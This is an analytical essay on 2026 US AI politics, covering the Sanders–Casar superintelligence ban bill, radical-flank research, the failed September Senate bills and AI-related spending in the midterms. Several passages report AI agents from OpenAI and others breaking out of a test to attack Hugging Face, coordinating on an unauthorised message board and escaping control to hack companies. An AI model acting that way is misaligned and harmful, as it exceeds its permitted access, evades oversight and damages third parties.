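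The bill goes further by banning systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for violations, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

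Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill as individuals. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Some AI safety advocates were less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted "a more measured approach".

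Alex Sobel makes a similar demand in his bill in the British Parliament. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the bills in both countries to fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

### Three reasons to ask for the impossible

People who defend such demands often make three claims without separating them. They say the demand widens the range of things politicians think they can say, makes moderate proposals look reasonable, and may itself become law later. Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

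| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It widens what politicians will say | Politicians who had avoided the subject take it up after the demand and cite it | They cite accidents or voters instead, or had already taken it up |
| It makes moderate proposals look reasonable | People support a modest bill more after hearing about the ban | Support for the modest bill stays the same or falls |
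| It may pass later | More sponsors in each Congress, then hearings and votes | The same few sponsors reintroduce it without result |

The first claim has some support. Sanders cited the letter and the statement in his March bill, months before the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack cannot explain why he took up the subject. He also seems to regard changing the conversation as part of the purpose, telling Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." But he is only one senator, and he already distrusted large technology companies, so his case is weak evidence. Better evidence would come from cautious members who began discussing superintelligence between October 2025 and June 2026.

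After June, the effect of the demand is much harder to separate from the effect of events. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies. It also quotes the three companies' promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. It mentions neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement. Company leaders were also calling for a slowdown that month, which made a pause easier for any politician to discuss.

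There is little evidence yet on the third claim, which is about the long run. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, called it a radical position that was "nevertheless gaining traction", but expected no AI bill to pass without Republican votes even if Democrats won both chambers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even a failed bill would show that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. That would be some evidence of Sanders's judgement but little evidence of how other politicians would vote.

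Past successes such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women are a poor guide to the odds that a radical demand will eventually pass. Both began as minority demands, so supporters of even a hopeless cause can cite them. Most people have forgotten the demands that failed, so a fair estimate would need a list of radical bills compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

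The claim about moderate proposals is the easiest to test, and sociologists have studied it as the "radical flank effect". A radical flank is a group with more extreme aims or tactics than the rest of its movement. It could make moderate groups look sensible by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The second was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, so it could be radical in both, one or neither.

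In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to end all human consumption of animals. In the climate experiment, it was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Groups with radical tactics blocked traffic and doused meat trucks in animal blood in the first experiment, and damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars in the second. Groups with moderate tactics held peaceful marches and teach-ins.

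Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast and identified with it more. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and his colleagues suspect that the public judges a group's character more by its actions than by its mission statement.

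This is a problem for anyone who expects the ban bill to help more modest ones. The bill's aims are radical, but introducing a bill and holding a press call are very conventional tactics. The closest match in the experiments is a group with radical aims and peaceful methods. Support for the moderate group was 5.12 when participants had first read about such a group, and 4.90 when they had first read about one that was moderate in every way. In the climate experiment, the figures were 70.2 and 68.4. Both differences are in the direction ban supporters would hope for, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

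Legislators might react differently from the public because they read bills for a living. A committee member choosing between two bills may pay more attention to their aims than someone reading about activists online. In the weeks after Sanders and Casar released their bill, other Democrats proposed milder measures, including a federal agency with an emergency switch to shut down models. This is consistent with the idea that the proposed ban made milder measures more acceptable, but Hashim and Irwin attribute the timing to the Democrats' wish for an alternative to bills that would preempt state laws.

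Other research on radical flanks is mixed, and most of it also concerns tactics. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested reactions to a British campaign over university catering and an American one against fracking. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the British experiment, but its only effect in the American one was to reduce support for the radicals. Surveys before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in 2022 found that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

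However, three experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people less supportive of the cause itself. Advocates should therefore be wary of concluding that AI safety needs more disruptive protests, because any gain for moderate groups would probably be small and the cause could lose support overall.

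*Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks help a movement's centre while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. If so, two of the claims for a ban conflict. A bill with no chance of passing is a harmless point of comparison, but as it gains sponsors and becomes more likely to pass, voters and legislators have more reason to think the whole movement wants it.

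### Does the demand hurt modest bills or divide advocates?

Critics fear that opponents will present every modest bill as a first step towards a ban. Simpson and colleagues accept that opponents could weaken the effect or even reverse it by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Their experiments did not test this, because participants never heard from opponents. Radical aims did no measurable damage to the moderate group in either experiment, and they greatly reduced support only for the group that held them. The researchers also expect moderates to benefit if they openly distance themselves from radicals. Steinhauser did this politely when he praised the sponsors but declined to endorse their bill.

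The bill has divided people who agree that AI needs much stronger regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. He objected that a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind, and that the bill neglected present harms in favour of hypothetical ones.

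Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's version would let developers build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. This is closer to the 2025 statement than the bill is, because it gives companies a condition to meet and a reason to work on safety. It would still stop any company that could not meet the condition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a regulator could lift the prohibition or only Congress could.

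The sponsors respond to concerns about competition by saying the ban should become international. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence, which Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause until such an agreement exists.

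A bill can also lose allies who had supported a general statement. At a Future of Life Institute conference in September, where Bannon also appeared, Casar proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control", and Janssen reports that the room applauded vigorously. But the bill's sponsors had to choose an enforcer, and they chose a new cabinet department, which suited progressives but was harder for conservatives to support than Casar's statement.

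### How much the drafting matters

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the most detailed case against the bill's text. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which makes vague wording more dangerous for anyone who has to obey it.

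One reply is that advocates only need to communicate a goal, and that legislators and their lawyers can work out the details. This is a good defence of the 2023 letter but a weaker one of a bill, which is meant to supply those details. Sponsors can also reply that Congress rewrites almost everything it passes. In California, Scott Wiener's first bill was heavily amended and then vetoed before a narrower one became law.

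How much the flaws matter depends on the bill's purpose. If Sanders and Casar mainly want candidates to discuss superintelligence, a loose definition does them little harm beyond some hostile articles. If they want a text that Congress can adopt quickly after a disaster, as Jason Green-Lowe wanted for the Center for AI Policy's model bill, it has to work as written, because there will be little time to fix it.

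### Inside and outside work

Supporters of radical demands often point to the animal welfare movement, in which "inside" groups cooperate with the institutions they want to change and "outside" groups put pressure on them. The Good Food Institute, for example, welcomed an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a company growing meat from cells, while the Humane League ran campaigns against Tyson. More radical activists from Direct Action Everywhere have entered farms at night to film the conditions and remove animals. Such pressure gives a company a reason to make a deal with the more agreeable groups.

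AI safety once consisted almost entirely of inside work, such as research, government jobs and posts at AI companies, so the comparison with the animal movement is a fair argument for adding some outside pressure. The comparison fits a ban on superintelligence less well. A meat company can give up cages for hens and keep selling eggs, and every hen that leaves a cage benefits even if other companies do nothing. A company that stops short of superintelligence achieves much less if a rival builds it anyway. The animal movement's outside groups also rely on their tactics, which were what changed opinions in Simpson's experiments, whereas Sanders is a senator using ordinary Senate procedures.

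The division between insiders and outsiders is also less clear in AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban, whereas slaughterhouse managers would be unlikely to back an end to meat. The employees' support gives the demand some credibility that outside activists could not, and makes it harder for a company to dismiss the demand as ignorance of the technology.

### Casar's narrower ban

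By November 2026 Casar was asking for less. Early that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The next day, according to Reason, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

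In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against this would be an important priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. A bill limited to self-improvement could leave out the cabinet department and the general pause, which would remove two reasons for conservatives to oppose it. Opponents of regulation would still object in principle.

A narrower ban may be no easier to write. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so a law would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. Legislators could require a person to approve each major training run, but someone who approved everything the AI suggested would satisfy that rule without controlling much. When the interviewer asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses "recursive self-improvement" once, without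 defining it.

He was no longer alone in wanting such limits. Gavin Newsom's recommendations for California, published a week later, included one too. But Newsom justified his recommendations by citing the year's AI incidents, so they are weak evidence that the calls for a ban had influenced him.

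## September 2026: trying to legislate during a surge of public alarm

Casar's narrower ban was one of many AI proposals members of Congress made in autumn 2026. In mid-September, the heads of several AI companies, the Senate majority leader and many Democrats all called for safeguards within a few days of each other. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Advocates often hear that they should have bills and sponsors ready before a policy window opens. September 2026 is a good test of that advice because the most important bill was not ready, though some others were.

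### From the July break-in to the September alarm

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

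The Senate's main bill was already under way by then. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on 30 July the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee would have to handle it. Cruz had scheduled a pre-recess markup, the session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety.

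On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which alarmed lawmakers. Around that time, several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. The day after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

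On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, and the other two backed him. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Thune spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" for their bill. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) notes that until that weekend, much of Washington's debate about AI had concerned data centres and their electricity use.

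Congress had very little time, because the House planned to leave at the end of that week and return only after the November election. On Monday a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson gave no sign that he would. By Wednesday, four days after the company leaders' call, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, considered the window for action before the election "essentially shut".

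### Two Senate bills

Thune was an especially well-placed sponsor for the bill he was writing with Klobuchar, because he decided which bills reached the Senate floor. The two had also got a related bill through committee in the previous Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the new draft's terms from a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

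These terms went well beyond the disclosure laws in California and New York, and a duty of care had been one of the most contested parts of SB 1047. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text, and they had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing.

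On 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and assess the danger of serious incidents, including loss of control. They wrote that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley also presented the bill as a modest step. He thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted to make sure it continued.

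### What stopped them

President Trump was the most powerful opponent. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Few Republicans wanted to contradict him before an election. Thune contradicted him mildly, telling reporters that "Congress has a job to do". Johnson largely deferred to the White House. He told reporters that Congress was not the expert on AI, and he had said on a podcast that he had never used a chatbot.

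Talks on the Thune and Klobuchar bill continued after Trump's post and had problems of their own, so his opposition does not fully explain what happened to the bill. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that she had raised concerns publicly on 9 September. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, who did not expect a vote and pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities.

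Two senators turned to unanimous consent, which would have let the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objected. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on 16 September with a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI systems. He chose a narrow bill because he thought a broader one on AI "would be impossible" before the election.

On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a more ambitious bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable standards, and required developers of frontier models to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, and the bill went no further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too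 much authority, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He also warned against legislating "hastily", a complaint that had some merit because Warner's bill did not yet have a number.

The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Thune and Klobuchar talks had stalled. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

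| Bill | State of the text in September | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar | Unpublished | Disagreement over testing, government power and preemption; Trump; little time |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in 2025 | Too little support to reach the floor; Trump; little time |
| Kennedy's kill switch | Short and narrow | Needed every senator's consent |
| Warner's AI Safety Board | Written but not yet numbered | Cruz's objection |

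The House and the president would probably have stopped all four even if the Senate had agreed. But the first obstacle to the Thune and Klobuchar bill was a dispute over preemption, which a neutral president would not have settled. Republicans wanted preemption in any federal standard, while Cantwell and many other Democrats would not accept it without strong rules in return.

### From the White House lunch to the December bills

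On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives. The White House then released a joint commitment, signed by Trump and the executives, which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify" some of the steps later. Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised no legislation.

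Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Advocates had wanted compulsory audits for years but had won them only in Illinois. Such a demand is much less secure than a law, because a president can drop it without asking Congress.

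Democrats used October to prepare for the next Congress. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would force through a bill during the lame-duck session and wanted an alternative ready. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a House bill that would have a federal agency set standards and would include an emergency switch to shut down models. On 7 October Cantwell published a framework calling for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

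Cantwell's framework did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium on state laws, replied that there would be "no compromise" until she took preemption seriously. Cantwell was in line to chair the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, which they did in November, so her position now matters more than Cruz's.

Trump's position after the election was less clear. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

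By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier models. Beyer and Jacobs had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

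They considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the draft in March 2027, companies would not have to follow them until September 2028.

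### What past focusing events produced

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how American policymakers reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, largely because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety and had proposals to promote. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief after them.

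The July break-in fits Birkland's definition reasonably well, and AI safety advocates were organised and had proposals. But the alarm in September came mainly from warnings by people in the industry. A warning is easier to dismiss than an accident, and Trump could call it a hoax because most voters had not seen anyone get hurt. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, seemed to make a similar distinction. He thought the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", but could otherwise wait for the lame-duck session.

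The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is an encouraging precedent for advocates. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade without agreeing, partly because members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The spill helped end the stalemate, and the Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months later, in August 1990. It left states free to impose stricter liability. A similar delay after the Hugging Face attack would put a federal AI law at the end of 2027.

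Other events have produced many bills and few laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, found that a mass shooting in a US state led to 15% more gun bills in that state's legislature over the following year. The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75%, while under Democratic control there was no significant effect.

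The same pattern held in September 2026, when a rush of proposals produced no statute. The gun study also shows that a crisis can help the other side. If Republicans had used the alarm to pass a weak federal standard that overrode state laws, AI safety advocates could have ended up worse off than before Coxon resigned.

Reporters in September cited times when Congress had acted quickly after a crisis. The Associated Press mentioned the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and Solender mentioned the 2022 gun safety law. These are successes that people remember, so they are weak evidence of how often a crisis leads to a law. In all three cases, though, the president wanted Congress to act, while advocates in September 2026 did not have the president's support. Even that support is not always enough. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy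 Hook Elementary School, a bipartisan proposal on background checks that President Obama backed fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

### Were drafted bills what was missing?

Jason Green-Lowe, former head of the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that many good proposals were "orphaned", meaning nobody was taking them to the people who could adopt them. He listed eleven, including insurance requirements for AI developers and a crisis hotline between governments. He wanted researchers to write bills, because politicians are too busy to work out the details of someone else's idea and will usually turn to something easier.

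Writing a bill also forces its drafters to make decisions early. When CAIP showed its model bill to people in Washington, one of the most common questions was which department would run the proposed office. CAIP learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Department of Commerce, did not want to enforce safety rules, so it concluded that the department would need a separate regulator. All three of the December bills put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. This shows that advocates can settle such questions long before Congress is ready to vote, though it does not show that CAIP influenced the bills.

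In September, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had a complete text and sponsors from both parties. So did a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Having a complete text and bipartisan sponsors was not enough to get either bill a vote that month.

The Thune and Klobuchar bill supports Green-Lowe's argument better, since it had the most powerful sponsor and no public text. If Cruz's committee had approved it in July, Thune could have tried to bring it to the floor on 14 September. But the text was late mostly because the senators disagreed about testing, government power and state laws, and a skilled drafter could not have resolved those disagreements. Advocates could have helped by working out beforehand which terms on preemption they would accept, but in their joint letter of 16 September to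 Senate leaders they simply demanded that states remain free to go further.

A rough calculation shows how much a finished text might have improved a bill's chances of becoming law. Suppose a bill becomes law only if its text is ready, the Senate passes it, the House passes it and the president signs it. The probabilities used for these steps are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

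| Situation | Text ready | Senate | House | President | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, text unlikely to be ready | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.9% |
| September, text probably ready | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Friendlier House, text unlikely to be ready | 30% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Friendlier House, text probably ready | 90% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 10.8% |

Preparation triples the chance of a law in both situations, but it adds less than two percentage points in September and about seven with a friendlier House. Advocates should therefore expect little from a finished bill while the Speaker and the president oppose it, but they should still write one because they cannot know when that will change. Preparation also answers the objection that Congress is acting in haste. Cruz raised that objection to Warner's bill, and he could not have done so as easily if the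 bill had been through hearings.

Herweg's distinction between an agenda window and a decision window describes September well. AI safety moved to the top of the agenda in a weekend, but the people who controlled the decision did not want to act at any point before the election. The agenda window also stayed open longer than reporters expected in mid-September, since the December bills were more detailed and in some ways stricter than the September ones.

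### Company leaders as allies

Advocates might have expected support from AI companies to help most with Republicans in Congress, who wanted the industry to help design any federal standard. It had some effect. Thune spoke to Klobuchar within hours of the leaders' call on 12 September. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Commerce Committee's talks. Such support also made it harder to claim that regulation would ruin the industry, as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 had in California.

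But Johnson drew a different conclusion from the same call, telling reporters that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should do it themselves. The joint commitment at the White House then gave him a voluntary alternative to point to. The executives may have had good reasons to sign, since Gold (2026) described them in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* as enjoying a warm welcome from the president while bracing for a Democratic Congress. Advocates who rely on companies should expect them to keep on good terms with whoever is in power, even when that weakens the case for a law.

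The usual reply to Johnson is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals. Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Companies could try to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press.

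Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies also included a waiver. Researchers had proposed one in 2021, but as far as Green-Lowe knew in 2025, nobody had written the letter for an official to sign. The waiver is a better example of missing preparation than any of the Senate bills, because the administration could have considered it without a vote in Congress. Companies run much less legal risk when they ask for a law together than when they discuss safety among themselves, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition.

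In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what such a law should contain. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

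Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. For example, a $10 million safety test is a small expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Trump made a cruder version of the argument in September, when he asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

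Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such alliances can still succeed. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they sold more when the bars were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money and a strong interest in keeping the laws in place. AI safety advocates who work with Anthropic risk playing the same role as the Baptists. They may get their law, but its details may suit the company better than the public.

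The best way to judge the charge is to look at whom each provision would burden. Amodei's waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give their rivals time to catch up. That is an odd request from a company that only wants to protect its lead. Outside testing and resident evaluators are more open to suspicion, because large companies can afford them most easily. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting smaller developers, as California did with its revenue threshold, or by having the government pay for the tests.

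A company's support is also more convincing when other people wrote the bill and the company accepts provisions it dislikes. The SAFE AI Act draft shares several ideas with Amodei's plan, such as evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development, so its sponsors can expect the same accusation. Their strongest answer is probably the draft's liability section, which would make developers pay for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders.

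## The 2026 midterm elections: spending on candidates

Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz were able to hold up AI bills in September 2026 because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, in the first midterms where people from the AI industry spent heavily on candidates. Some of the money came from opponents of strict regulation and some from AI safety advocates and their allies. Most safety advocates had until then tried to persuade whoever held office, but now they were also trying to influence who got elected.

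Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Several have a sister non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

### How election spending could change policy

A group can try to change policy by electing allies, deterring opponents, or showing other politicians that they can safely support a position. One vote among 435 in the House seldom decides whether a bill passes, so electing an ally matters most when the candidate would write bills and spend years working to pass them.

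Spending against one candidate can deter politicians who are not in the race. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost, and other members of Congress could see that criticising the industry might lose them their seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding friends in both parties.

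Advocates can try to achieve the opposite by helping a politician who is attacked for backing strict rules to win. Others may then decide that they can back such rules too. A group can also lose a race and still impress the politicians who were watching. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, made this point in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) when he described the spending as partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

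### Four groups and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state ones. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna jointly gave another $25 million. It has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed, a project by the technology writer Molly White.

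Public First formed a few months later to counter it and also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads the Democratic one, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads the other. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Public First mainly supports candidates who favour rules on frontier models.

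Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attack candidates. Gage classes both as populist because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails raises money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and had collected $11.7 million by mid-October. It opposes candidates whom Leading the Future supports, to make the industry's money a liability. Tomorrow Together relies on Democratic donors, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending in October.

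### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future made him its main target. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that the group's attacks prompted groups linked to Anthropic to spend on his behalf. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 39% to 35%.

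Reports agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, but their figures for spending in his favor range from $13 million to $19 million. Much of the difference comes from whether they count only Public First or also include allies such as a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives about $18 million with Larsen's group included.

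Bores therefore seems to have had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him. But Lasher also benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adding that to the money spent attacking Bores gives about $18 million, so the two sides were roughly even.

The result is weak evidence about what voters thought of AI regulation. Lasher was the favourite. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as a successor, and Governor Kathy Hochul had endorsed him. The candidates' views on Israel were also a key focus of the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026).

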